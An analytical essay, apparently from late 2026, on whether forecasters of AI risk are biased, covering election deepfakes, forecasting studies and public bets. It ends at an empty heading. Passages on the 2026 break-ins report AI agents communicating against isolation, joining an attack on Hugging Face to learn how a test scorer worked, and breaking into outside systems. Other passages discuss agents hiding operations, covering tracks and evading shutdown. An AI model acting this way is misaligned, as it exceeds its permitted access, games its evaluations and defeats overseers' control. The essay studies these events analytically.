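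The year was much calmer. PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Images and Deepfakes Had Little Effect on 2024 Elections* (2024) reports that the Alan Turing Institute found only 27 viral pieces of AI content during the British, French and European Union elections. That assessment could still change. Tech Brew's *What happened to the AI election* (2024) notes that it took about two years to uncover what had happened in the 2016 American election.

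Narayanan and Kapoor correctly predicted that AI would not cause a misinformation apocalypse, but they gave no probability, and only an extreme outcome would have proved them wrong. In a scenario he wrote in 2021, Kokotajlo wrongly predicted a rise in AI propaganda. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that this rise had not materialized, though it praises the scenario's accuracy on many other points. In a comment at Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo confirmed that he was referring to this scenario when he admitted that such propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared".

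The warnings may have helped prevent the harm. Lawfare credits public policies and private norms with preventing misuse, and the R Street Institute gives months of public warnings as one reason deepfakes caused no widespread disruption. There is some evidence for both explanations. OpenAI blocked hundreds of thousands of requests for images of candidates in the month before the US election. PetaPixel also reports that social media users were more likely to mistake real photos for AI images than the reverse, as one would expect from people who had heard many warnings.

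The evidence for a false alarm is stronger. Lawmakers in 20 American states had passed new restrictions, but Governing's *Concerns About AI Election Impacts Are Overblown (So Far)* reports that the laws against political deepfakes went largely unenforced. Many of the requests OpenAI blocked may have been jokes, and other AI tools were easy to find. Researchers interviewed for PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* thought AI mattered little because propagandists had older methods that worked at least as well. If they are right, AI's effect would have been small even without precautions.

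The 2026 US midterms could help decide between the two explanations. If studies find that AI-made content was much more common than in 2024 but still swayed few voters, precautions will be a poor explanation for its small effect in 2024. If it swayed many, the 2024 warnings will look early rather than false. Counts of AI-made ads aren't enough to score a forecast that AI would sway voters, because they measure how much AI was used rather than its effect on voters.

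### The break-ins of 2026

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was much larger than the cases Anthropic reported. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had communicated when they were supposed to work in isolation. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but the company could redact non-public information. Cotra and Greenblatt had also published their own forecasts, so they weren't neutral graders.

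In Anthropic's four cases, the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected. On July 30, the company described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures. It later concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. A question about "misaligned" AI could therefore have resolved differently a few weeks later. Anthropic also did not discover one of the four break-ins until August, seven months after it happened. A question about whether any AI would break into an outside system by the end of June could have resolved "No" even though one already had.

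The closest thing to an advance forecast is Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025). Its 14 forecasters gave a median date of July 2028 and a 25% chance that it would happen before the end of January 2027. By November 2025, there were 16 forecasters and the median had moved to November 2028. If the Hugging Face attack counts, it came at least two years before either median, and the median had moved further from the correct date.

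But forecasters can also expect harm too soon. Metaculus' *When will an agentized LLM system like Auto GPT be first reported* (2023) asked when someone would first use an AI agent to do significant harm. The median answer from 43 people in 2023 was May 2024, and the question was still unresolved more than a year after that date. Either the forecast was too early, or the harm had happened and nobody had ruled on it.

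Members of the concerned camp have underestimated danger too. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra calls the attack "far more severe than I expected" and lists five things she had wrong, including its scale and the agents' motives. However, she described these beliefs after the attack and gave no probability. AI Digest's respondents, most of whom were worried about AI, also forecast OpenAI's risk levels too low, including the one for biological and similar weapons.

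After the break-ins, other people claimed to have foreseen them. In August 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology published *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, which matches the break-ins to a set of warning signs. Warning signs without dates or probabilities don't show how likely anyone thought a break-in was that year.

Skeptical readings also came after the event. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, published by the security company Sophos, treats the attack mainly as a failure of containment, as LeCun does. Constellation Research, in *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, asks whether the disclosure was marketing. These are interpretations of what happened, so they can't be scored as forecasts.

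The containment reading implies that break-ins should stop once companies isolate their tests properly, which can be tested. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security alone to be enough. In Anthropic's simulated repeat of one scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. This is some early evidence that the behavior has become less common but hasn't disappeared, though Anthropic is cautious about how far a simulation can predict real conduct.

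Before the break-ins, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that rule-breaking systems would face immediate shutdown and redesign. Both companies have since changed their safeguards, which fits the prediction of redesign. The prediction of immediate shutdown fits less well, because the attack on Hugging Face went on for days and Anthropic took months to notice one of its cases. But Narayanan and Kapoor's example was a robot breaking traffic laws in public, where people would notice much sooner than in a company's internal tests.

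Forecasting an AI incident and forecasting how people will react to it require separate questions. In December 2025, traders on Manifold's *Will there be a warning shot before October 20, 2026?* put the chance at 18%. To qualify, a single event had to make more than two major AI organizations sharply shift their effort toward alignment, so a severe break-in that companies ignored would not count.

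Cotra has since forecast that within six months, or by about the end of February 2027, the most advanced agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. But nobody can directly observe whether agents have that ability. She also thinks future agents may cover their tracks better, so she could read a winter without known incidents as a sign of safety or of concealment. The concerned camp has now overestimated election propaganda and underestimated the break-ins, while Narayanan and Kapoor were right about the propaganda and only partly right about the response to rule-breaking. None of these forecasts had both a probability and resolution rules, so they can't show that either camp is biased.

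## Can the two camps agree in advance on what would change their minds?

People in both camps have looked for events in the next few years that would settle some of their disagreement, and they have found very little. In the most careful attempt, the best event they found would, by their own estimates, close only about one percentage point of a gap of more than 20. By late 2026, AI had very probably solved a famous open problem in mathematics, which was one of the striking events on their list. Their answers imply that this should barely have changed either side's views.

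### Eight weeks of organized argument

An adversarial collaboration is a study that people on opposite sides of a dispute design or carry out together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes one that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. Karger and colleagues had found that four months of discussion in the institute's 2022 tournament moved neither side. For the 2023 study, the institute sorted people by how likely they thought a catastrophe was, so the groups match the concerned and skeptical camps much better than the tournament's experts and superforecasters did.

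All 11 skeptics had taken part in the tournament and given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. The institute picked these nine superforecasters and two domain experts for their good reasoning and cooperative manner. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and the institute expected them to put the risk above 10%. To find them, it started with names from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and then searched more widely.

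The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. That meant human extinction, or a collapse so deep that for at least a million years the population stayed below one million or the world economy produced less than $1 trillion a year.

The skeptics had extra reading on the case for concern, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists in AI risk. Everyone argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other camp. The pair had to summarize each other's views and then look for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds about the main question. The median skeptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31.

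| Median estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of the six attributed their change to growing government and public attention to AI risk, which had little to do with the skeptics' arguments. At the end, the least worried member of the concerned group estimated 2.4% and the most worried skeptic estimated 2%, so the two groups' estimates still didn't overlap.

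Adversarial collaborations in other fields seem to change more minds, though not many. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of the scholars who answered said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated.

### How the study scored a crux

Participants and organizers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The institute turned the most promising into 33 questions that people answered in about ten minutes each, and four that they spent about an hour on. All but one resolve by 2030.

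To score a crux, a participant gives a current estimate of the risk, a probability that the crux event will happen, and a new estimate of the risk if it does. The estimate if it doesn't happen follows by arithmetic, because the two possible estimates must average out to the current one. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown, and would then raise her estimate to 28%. If it doesn't happen, her estimate must be

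(20% − 0.35 × 28%) / 0.65 ≈ 15.7%

Alice therefore has a 35% chance of moving up by 8 points and a 65% chance of moving down by 4.3. The rises and falls cancel on average, but the average size of the move, ignoring direction, is about 5.6 points.

The study doesn't measure changes of mind in percentage points, because going from 0.1% to 0.2% is often a bigger change than going from 15% to 18%. It uses a logarithmic score instead. Under this rule, a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. The value of a crux is the amount by which learning its answer should improve the person's score on the catastrophe question. If p is the current estimate and q the new one, the expected improvement is

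q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The scorer works this out for a "yes" and for a "no", then averages the two, weighted by how likely the person thinks each answer is. Alice's crux scores 0.0045 using base-10 logarithms. Learning for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe would be worth 0.217 to her, so the crux is about 2% as informative. The concerned group's better cruxes scored close to this. For each person's own best question, the median was higher, at 5% of the value of knowing for certain in the concerned group and 10% among the skeptics.

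### One crux, two people

A crux can change minds without bringing people closer together, so the study scored convergence separately. The question that did the most to bring people together was whether METR (called ARC Evals in 2023) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can devise effective plans to replicate themselves, can acquire resources, and can evade being switched off "in the wild".

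Rosenberg and colleagues work through the numbers for a typical pair, whom they call Blake and Yael:

| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current estimate of catastrophe | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that the answer is "yes" | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Estimate after a "yes" | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Estimate after a "no" | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

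A "yes" would push them further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. A "no" would bring them closer. To average the two outcomes, the study needs one probability that represents both people, and it takes the geometric mean of their odds, which gives 22.2%. The expected gap is then

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

That is about one point less than the current gap. Rosenberg and colleagues report a slightly larger reduction of 5.35%, or 1.2 points, apparently because they measure disagreement on the logarithmic scale.

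This narrowing comes entirely from Blake and Yael's disagreement about whether the event will happen. If we use Yael's 31.5%, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because nobody can rationally expect to change their mind in a particular direction. If we use Blake's 15%, it shrinks to 20.9. Another pair, Flint and Riley, disagreed far more about the event, giving it 1% and 55%, and resolving the same question would remove 23% of their disagreement. So two people who give a near-term event the same probability can't expect it to bring them closer, however dramatic it is.

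The skeptics' low starting point also limits how far they can expect to raise their estimates. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance that they will ever put it at 1% or above.

Some questions would probably widen the gap. One was whether at least three of five well-known researchers in alignment (getting AI to act as people intend) would say by 2030 that they had halved their estimates of catastrophe. Riley's estimate would drop from 30% to 15% if they did and rise to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire, the skeptic in this pair, would stay at 0.0000001% either way. Both thought a "no" more likely, so they should expect to end up further apart.

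### The cruxes in late 2026

The table shows each group's median answers to ten of the questions. The medians in a row can come from different people, so they aren't always arithmetically consistent.

| Event by about 2030 | Chance, concerned | Chance, skeptics | Concerned group's risk estimate if yes / no | Skeptics' risk estimate if yes / no | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | 10% | 20% | 20% / 24% | 0.12% / 0.10% | Very probably yes |
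| METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 23% | 1.0% / 0.10% | Open |
| A developer disables a costly AI after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | 30% / 18% | 0.20% / 0.12% | Arguable |
| AI forecasts better than a team of ten superforecasters | 33% | 19% | 26% / 21% | 0.20% / 0.10% | Disputed |
| AI causes two disasters, the second about ten times as large | 5% | 0.25% | 17% / 23% | 1.3% / 0.10% | Not so far |
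| Major powers declare war on each other for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% / 19% | 0.20% / 0.12% | Not so far |
| Researchers find a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% / 24% | 0.10% / 0.10% | Not so far |
| Three of five alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.10% / 0.10% | Open |
| The median superforecaster from 2022 puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% / 17% | 1.0% / 0.02% | Needs a survey in 2030 |
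| The US government requires testing before AI is deployed | 80% | 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.10% / 0.10% | Open |

The mathematics question covers the Millennium Prize problems, among others, and resolves "yes" only if a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers agrees that AI supplied the key pieces of a solution. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations should qualify, unless the panel decides that the key pieces came from the mathematician who disputes the credit. The skeptics had thought such a result twice as likely as the concerned group had, so a "yes" favors the skeptics' forecast by 2 to 1. Neither group said it would learn much from the answer. The median concerned participant would be slightly less worried after a "yes" than after a "no", and the median skeptic would put the risk at 0.12% instead of 0.10%.

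The METR question could do much more to separate the camps' forecasts. A "yes" would favor the concerned group by 25 to 1, while a "no" would favor the skeptics by about 1.3 to 1. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face does not amount to a finding that AI agents can do all three things the question lists. METR's Cotra forecast that agents will probably be able to run a hidden operation inside an AI company by about February 2027, which suggests she didn't think they clearly could yet.

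If the answer turns out to be "yes", the median skeptic would put the risk at 1%, ten times their earlier estimate, and the median concerned participant would put it at 25%. The two estimates would still differ by a factor of 25, down from 250.

The break-ins come closer to settling the question about shutting down an AI that seeks power. Autonomous hacking is on that question's list of qualifying behavior, but the developer must also disable or destroy the system in response. OpenAI and Anthropic changed the safeguards around their models, which may not count.

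Some questions are useful for scoring the camps but not for changing their minds. The two groups were 70 points apart on whether the US government would require testing, so the answer will show that one of them badly misjudged American politics. But the median participant in each group said the answer would not change their estimate of the chance of catastrophe at all. They said the same about whether the US economy would grow by an average of 4% a year.

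The camps need not have moved closer together by now, because most of the expected narrowing on the METR question comes from a "no", which nobody can declare before the end of 2030. Until then the question can only resolve "yes", which would widen the gap between Blake and Yael and narrow the gap between the group medians by only about one point.

The Forecasting Research Institute doesn't appear to have gone back to the participants to ask whether their views have changed as they said they would. It plans to check whose short-run forecasts were accurate once most of the questions resolve in 2030. Anyone else could do the same, because its public *adversarial-collab* repository lists the participants' forecasts under their aliases. Asking the same 22 people now would take little effort, and it would test whether people know what would change their minds, which the 2030 scores can't do.

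Participants may not know in advance what would change their minds. The concerned participants often said that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, but during the same two months, three of them lowered their estimates because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously.

### Why the groups stayed apart

Rosenberg and colleagues don't think misunderstanding was the main cause of the disagreement. In a closing survey, each group could list the other's best arguments in roughly the other's words. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed one exception. The skeptics left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, which was that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive.

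The omission matters because the two groups reason from different chains of events. Many skeptics thought that extinction requires a series of things to go wrong, any of which might not happen, while many in the concerned group thought that survival requires a series of things to go right. If each chain has five steps and each step has a 50% chance, the skeptics' reasoning gives about a 3% chance of extinction, and the concerned group's gives about a 3% chance of survival. No single event before 2030 will show which chain is the right one to start from.

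The two groups also disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics, even though both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. The skeptics expected that some important tasks would still need people and that robots would improve more slowly than software. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI and then not use it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

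This difference in timing is clearest in a survey about a broader set of bad outcomes. The set included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10, in each case because of AI:

| When at least one of these happens | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
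| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

Over the whole period, the skeptics' 30% is not far below the concerned group's 40%. (The skeptics' figures for the three periods add up to about 40% rather than 30% because medians needn't add up.) On one outcome the skeptics were more worried. They gave a 4% chance that people's misuse of AI would cause a large fall in well-being by 2100, while the concerned group gave 2%. So the 0.12% doesn't show that these skeptics think AI is safe. One skeptic said that a 1% risk would be high.

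The groups also disagreed about whether an AI would want to kill people. The concerned group expected almost any ambitious goal to give an AI reasons to seize resources and remove threats. The skeptics accepted that this could happen but saw no evidence that it was likely. They also stressed how hard it would be to kill everyone. That difficulty can't fully explain the disagreement, because the groups were nearly as far apart on whether AI would kill more than 60% of people within five years. The concerned group put the chance at 32% and the skeptics put it at 1%.

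Each group also trusted its own kind of expert. Among the questions that resolve by 2030, the most informative one for the skeptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried, and for the concerned group it was whether alignment researchers would become less worried. The median skeptic would learn nothing from the question about alignment researchers.

Readers of the institute's summary argued about whether this favors one side. One suggested that the concerned camp relies on long theoretical arguments because it predicts a break with history and so has to explain why the future will be different. Another replied that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong, and that failing to persuade smart people with a proven forecasting record is a strong sign that an argument isn't good enough. They also suspected that AI safety researchers have more to lose by changing their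 minds, since if they are right they are among the most important people in history.

The appeal to track records would be stronger if the records were about AI. Nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters from the 2022 tournament, where superforecasters gave, on average, about a 10% chance to the AI results that later happened. Several of the concerned participants also had strong public records on short-run questions.

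### How solid the estimates are

With 11 people in each group, one or two unusual participants can change a median. Rosenberg and colleagues tested this by repeatedly drawing new groups of 11 at random from the same participants. A few questions stayed near the top of the concerned group's ranking whichever people they drew, but the order of most questions in the skeptics' ranking was largely noise.

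The institute also recruited from the two ends of the debate, so it was unlikely to invite people who put the risk between 1% and 10%, who might have found different cruxes. Researchers at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, will also decide how several of the questions resolve if the answer is unclear.

Some answers changed a lot when people thought for longer. Participants considered the question about two growing disasters for ten minutes, and later for an hour. After ten minutes, the median concerned participant said the disasters would raise the risk to 37%. After an hour, the median was 17%, which was lower than the estimate if no disasters happened. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%, presumably because some people imagined the disasters prompting the world to act in time, while others saw them as the beginning of a final catastrophe.

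The concerned group was also split on the METR question. Some thought a "yes" would mean dangerous AI was arriving sooner. Others found it reassuring, because it would mean testers had caught the problem. Six of them said very fast economic growth would lower the risk of catastrophe, and five said it would raise it.

The question's wording also drew complaints. A skeptic called James pointed out that METR could answer "yes" about abilities that an AI only barely had, and that nothing in the question required the AI to harm anyone. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's LessWrong post worried instead that part of the question might be too hard to satisfy. The biggest models need specialized hardware, so one reading of the shutdown criterion would require work that would take a team of human engineers.

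People may appear to disagree about how to respond to an event when they are really imagining different events. Rosenberg and colleagues credit the forecaster Alex Lawsen with this point, and better wording wouldn't remove the problem. When asked how they would react to an AI that resists being shut down, a worried person imagines an AI defying powerful governments, and a skeptic imagines a technicality. The attack on Hugging Face shows a similar split. Cotra found it far more severe than she had expected, while LeCun blamed badly designed test environments. Even if the two camps had agreed beforehand that "a serious AI break-in" would count as evidence, they might have disagreed afterward about whether this attack qualified.

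Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) have since published the study in the peer-reviewed journal *Risk Analysis*, as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. The subtitle changed from the "potential and pitfalls" of adversarial collaboration to its "limits", which seems a fair description of the result. The institute has also looked for cruxes by asking experts to build networks of linked questions about AI risk, as McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) describe in *Conditional Trees*. The questions in the 2023 study each covered a single event, so they can't show how people would react if several surprising things happened together. Linked questions could help with this.

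### Where *AI 2027* and its critics agree

In November 2025, the *AI 2027* team and Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which grew out of their failed search for near-term disagreements. The essay depends on the idea of "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can do, but faster and more cheaply. Both sides expected that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. They agreed that until it arrives, AI will be a fairly normal technology that spreads gradually and speeds up research without transforming it. They also agreed that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade, the results will not be normal at all.

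They also agreed that progress could be uneven. AI might beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, yet neither side would be very surprised if it still couldn't be trusted to book a flight to Paris in 2029. Because this forecast is so broad, both sides are unlikely to get it wrong.

The two camps disagree about what happens later. *AI 2027* holds that AI will more likely than not fully automate AI research within a decade and then improve very quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor think that strong AGI can't be built in a laboratory alone and will need slow feedback from the real world. They expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years.

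The probabilities in Blake and Yael's case show why this agreement leaves so little for near-term events to settle. If both sides give the same probability to everything that might happen before 2029, neither can expect those events to narrow their disagreement. An event could still surprise both sides, but they would have to work out afterward what the surprise meant.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the decade. The essay contains no matching statement about *AI 2027*. A reader commenting on the essay asked what evidence from the next two or three years would most change each side's mind. The authors promised to keep working on measures that could tell the two futures apart.

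Events have already tested parts of the agreement. Both sides expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to "independently discover new science". The Navier–Stokes proof came ten months after the essay, though it is debatable whether mathematics is science and how independent the discovery was. They also expected AI to accelerate research, "but not dramatically so", and METR has since estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. In both cases, the two sides seem to have underestimated AI progress, which is evidence that they share a tendency to expect slow progress but doesn't show which camp is more biased.

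The two sides may no longer agree about the near term. By November 2026, *AI 2027* put the chance of AGI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%, using a slightly different definition. If Narayanan and Kapoor still expect what they expected a year earlier, the two sides now have the strong near-term disagreement that they couldn't find in 2025. It can be resolved in about 13 months, provided they can agree on who decides whether AGI has arrived.

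## Do bets and registered predictions give a fair test?

People who bet on AI have to agree in advance on what counts as winning and who decides. A registered prediction involves no money, but the forecaster similarly publishes a date, a probability and resolution rules before anyone knows the outcome. Both are better evidence of bias than remembered opinions. But whoever writes the questions can determine which way a forecaster appears to lean, and the best-known bets are about what AI can do, not whether it is dangerous.

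### What registration fixes and what it doesn't

A forecaster who has published ten predictions with written rules can't make them vaguer after the event or mention only the four that came true. Opponents who accepted an exam as a fair test in January will also look foolish if they dismiss it in December.

Forecasters still choose what to register, and a scorer who used only Marcus's annual lists would miss his dismissal of a forecast about AI mathematicians. He left mathematics off his list for 2026. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, thought world-class AI mathematicians would likely emerge within a year. Todd dates this forecast to July 2025 and reports that Marcus called it "pure fantasy". OpenAI solved a Millennium Prize problem about 14 months after Schmidt's forecast.

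The choice of questions can even reverse a forecaster's apparent lean. Suppose Dana forecasts what AI will be able to do by the end of next year. A skeptic writes five questions about jobs that AI keeps getting wrong, and an enthusiast writes five about tests on which scores are climbing:

| Skeptic's list | Dana's forecast | Happened? | Enthusiast's list | Dana's forecast | Happened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
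| Books a family holiday unaided | 60% | No | Scores 90% on a coding test | 70% | Yes |
| Files a small firm's taxes | 60% | Yes | Wins a mathematics contest | 70% | Yes |
| Runs a shop at a profit | 40% | No | Doubles its score on a science exam | 60% | Yes |
| Fixes a leaking tap | 20% | No | Finds a flaw in popular software | 60% | Yes |
| Writes a prize-winning novel | 20% | No | Gets full marks on a reading test | 40% | No |

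On the skeptic's list, Dana expected two successes and saw one. Her mean signed error is −0.2, so she looks too bold. On the enthusiast's list, she expected three and saw four, which gives +0.2 and makes her look too timid. Ten questions are too few to prove much, but longer lists by the same two people would probably have the same slant. Pooling the lists gives an error of zero, but only because they are the same length. If the pool had four of the skeptic's questions for every one of the enthusiast's, the error would be −0.12.

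Real lists have this problem too. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra says she chose her ten milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. The researchers Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu made a bet in 2022 against people who expected human-level AI soon. The milestones in their offer, *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, included programming tests, a mathematics medal and a robot that can wash dishes and put them away. According to Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, they would win only if at most one of the milestones occurred by the end of 2025. Two test results could therefore make them lose a bet about human-level AI, even if no robot met the dishwashing milestone.

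### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (December 2024), Marcus and Brundage set out a bet on ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. A panel acceptable to both will judge. The panel can count a task that nobody has tried, provided AI could do it with modest resources, which they suggest means about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. Ten separate systems, one for each task, wouldn't qualify.

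The panel hasn't ruled on any of the tasks, so the last column is only a rough reading of the evidence:

| Task | Human equivalent | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film's plot, jokes and characters | Ordinary adult | Unclear |
| Reliably answer questions about a new novel | Ordinary adult | Possibly done |
| Write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts | Ordinary adult | Probably not reliable enough |
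| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Ordinary adult | Not yet |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Expert | Probably not reliable enough |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description | Expert | Unclear |
| Write Pulitzer-caliber books | The very best | No sign of it |
| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays | The very best | No sign of it |
| Make Nobel-caliber discoveries | The very best | Arguable |
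| Turn published proofs into a form a computer can check | The very best | Probably close |

Marcus wrote on September 2, 2026, that AI had solved "approximately zero" of the bet's tasks. He has a stake in the answer. Jessica Taylor doesn't, and she was also cautious at the end of 2025, when she thought AI could perhaps handle the novels. Planned Obsolescence reports that Anthropic's Fable model finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours, but in the newer game Slay the Spire 2, AI agents won six of ten attempts at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at a slightly higher one. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that models score 60–90% on professional tests that include legal reasoning, which is too low for a lawyer who must never cite an invented case. METR's 27-hour time horizon is the length of software task that AI completes half the time, while the bet requires reliably bug-free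 code.

Mathematics has changed the most since Marcus gave his count. The Navier–Stokes proof covered in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) might satisfy the discovery task if the judges treat mathematics as science and think people contributed little. A month later, OpenAI released 722 articles of new results, which took its models an average of about three hours each, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). AI can now write computer-checked proofs of its own results, but the bet requires it to translate other people's proofs into computer-checkable form and to succeed on 20 papers out of 20. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026), Marcus allowed that the system behind the results could be a step toward artificial general intelligence, or could have "no generality whatsoever".

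Brundage loses the bet if AI fails more than two of the ten tasks. If it can't write Pulitzer-caliber books or Oscar-caliber screenplays, it has to do all eight of the others, including the obituaries. Marcus therefore looks more likely to win, and in early 2025 the forecast on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* put his chance at 83%. But his victory wouldn't show that AI had progressed slowly, because a system that solves famous open problems could still lose Brundage the bet by misstating someone's career in an obituary.

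Both men worry about very rapid progress, and Brundage wants "brakes" on it, so the bet isn't between the concerned camp and the skeptical one either.

### Alexander's five pictures

In June 2022, the best image generators could draw a fox, an astronaut and some lipstick, but often put the lipstick on the astronaut instead of the fox. Scott Alexander expected such problems to go away after "a few months" of research. A reader called Vitor thought that solving them would take something close to human-level intelligence. They bet $100 each on whether AI could correctly illustrate three of five descriptions by June 1, 2025, as Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* recounts. One description called for stained glass showing a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder holding a key. The AI would get ten attempts at each description, and at least one had to be right in every detail.

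| Date | Model | Descriptions drawn correctly | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google Imagen | 3 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google Imagen | 1 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander, with the agreed judge confirming his win |

Alexander announced in September 2022 that he had won, and readers objected. Surge AI, a data-labeling company, then had its staff check the pictures. One scene was supposed to contain a red basketball, but the ball looked orange. Without written terms and an outside grader, Alexander would probably have been recorded as the winner after three months.

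The deadline also affected who appeared to be biased. The 85 forecasters on Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) gave a 90% chance that Alexander would win that year, and he didn't, so they looked too optimistic. But the bet itself allowed until 2025, and Alexander won it, so by that deadline his opponent looked too pessimistic. Alexander won even though his own forecast of "a few months" was far too optimistic.

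The bet also didn't settle the underlying argument. In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agrees that Alexander won but denies that AI had mastered compositionality, the ability to build a whole correctly from its parts. The five descriptions had been public for three years, so companies could have trained their models on them. When Marcus asked the same model for a new scene that included a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, it failed four times in a row. Alexander had also found a harder description that the model failed on.

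The terms were also generous, because the model got ten attempts at each scene. A model that drew each scene correctly only one time in ten would still have had about a 77% chance of winning. This didn't affect the result, since GPT-4o got all five scenes right on the first try. But in January 2024, while still confident that AI would win by 2025, Surge AI had already asked how well the bet measured an understanding of images.

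### Caplan's exams

The economist Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT a D on one of his midterm exams. He argued in *AI Bet!* that at least 95% of new technologies are greatly oversold, and he bet Barnett $500 at even odds that AI wouldn't soon do much better on his exams. Barnett wins if an AI gets an A on at least five of six Caplan exams by January 30, 2029. Caplan grades the exams, but Barnett can appeal to another economist.

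Three months later, GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100 on the same exam, an A and the equivalent of the fourth-highest mark in the class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that he wouldn't have been surprised by a C that year, a B in three years and a mixture of As and Bs by 2029. He wondered whether the model had seen the answers on his blog, so he gave it an exam from a new course. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports that it got the top score.

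Caplan was grading against his own financial interest, which makes these grades more credible than most. Barnett, in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, graded the first exam separately and also gave it an A, though not by a huge margin. Caplan had clearly underestimated AI, and he said base rates had failed him. A reader of his original post had explained that relying on base rates is weak because someone who always expects a new technology to disappoint will be right at least 95% of the time but miss every one that matters.

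Caplan still refused to concede, because he thought he had a 10–15% chance of winning through luck. Barnett had also paid his $500 in advance, so inflation reduced the value of anything Caplan might have to pay back. A bet can therefore stay open after the bettor has stopped believing the claim behind it. Other losers concede early. The mathematician Daniel Litt bet Besiroglu in March 2025 that AI wouldn't be able to write number theory papers worthy of a leading journal within five years. He had conceded by August 2026, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*.

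### What the odds reveal

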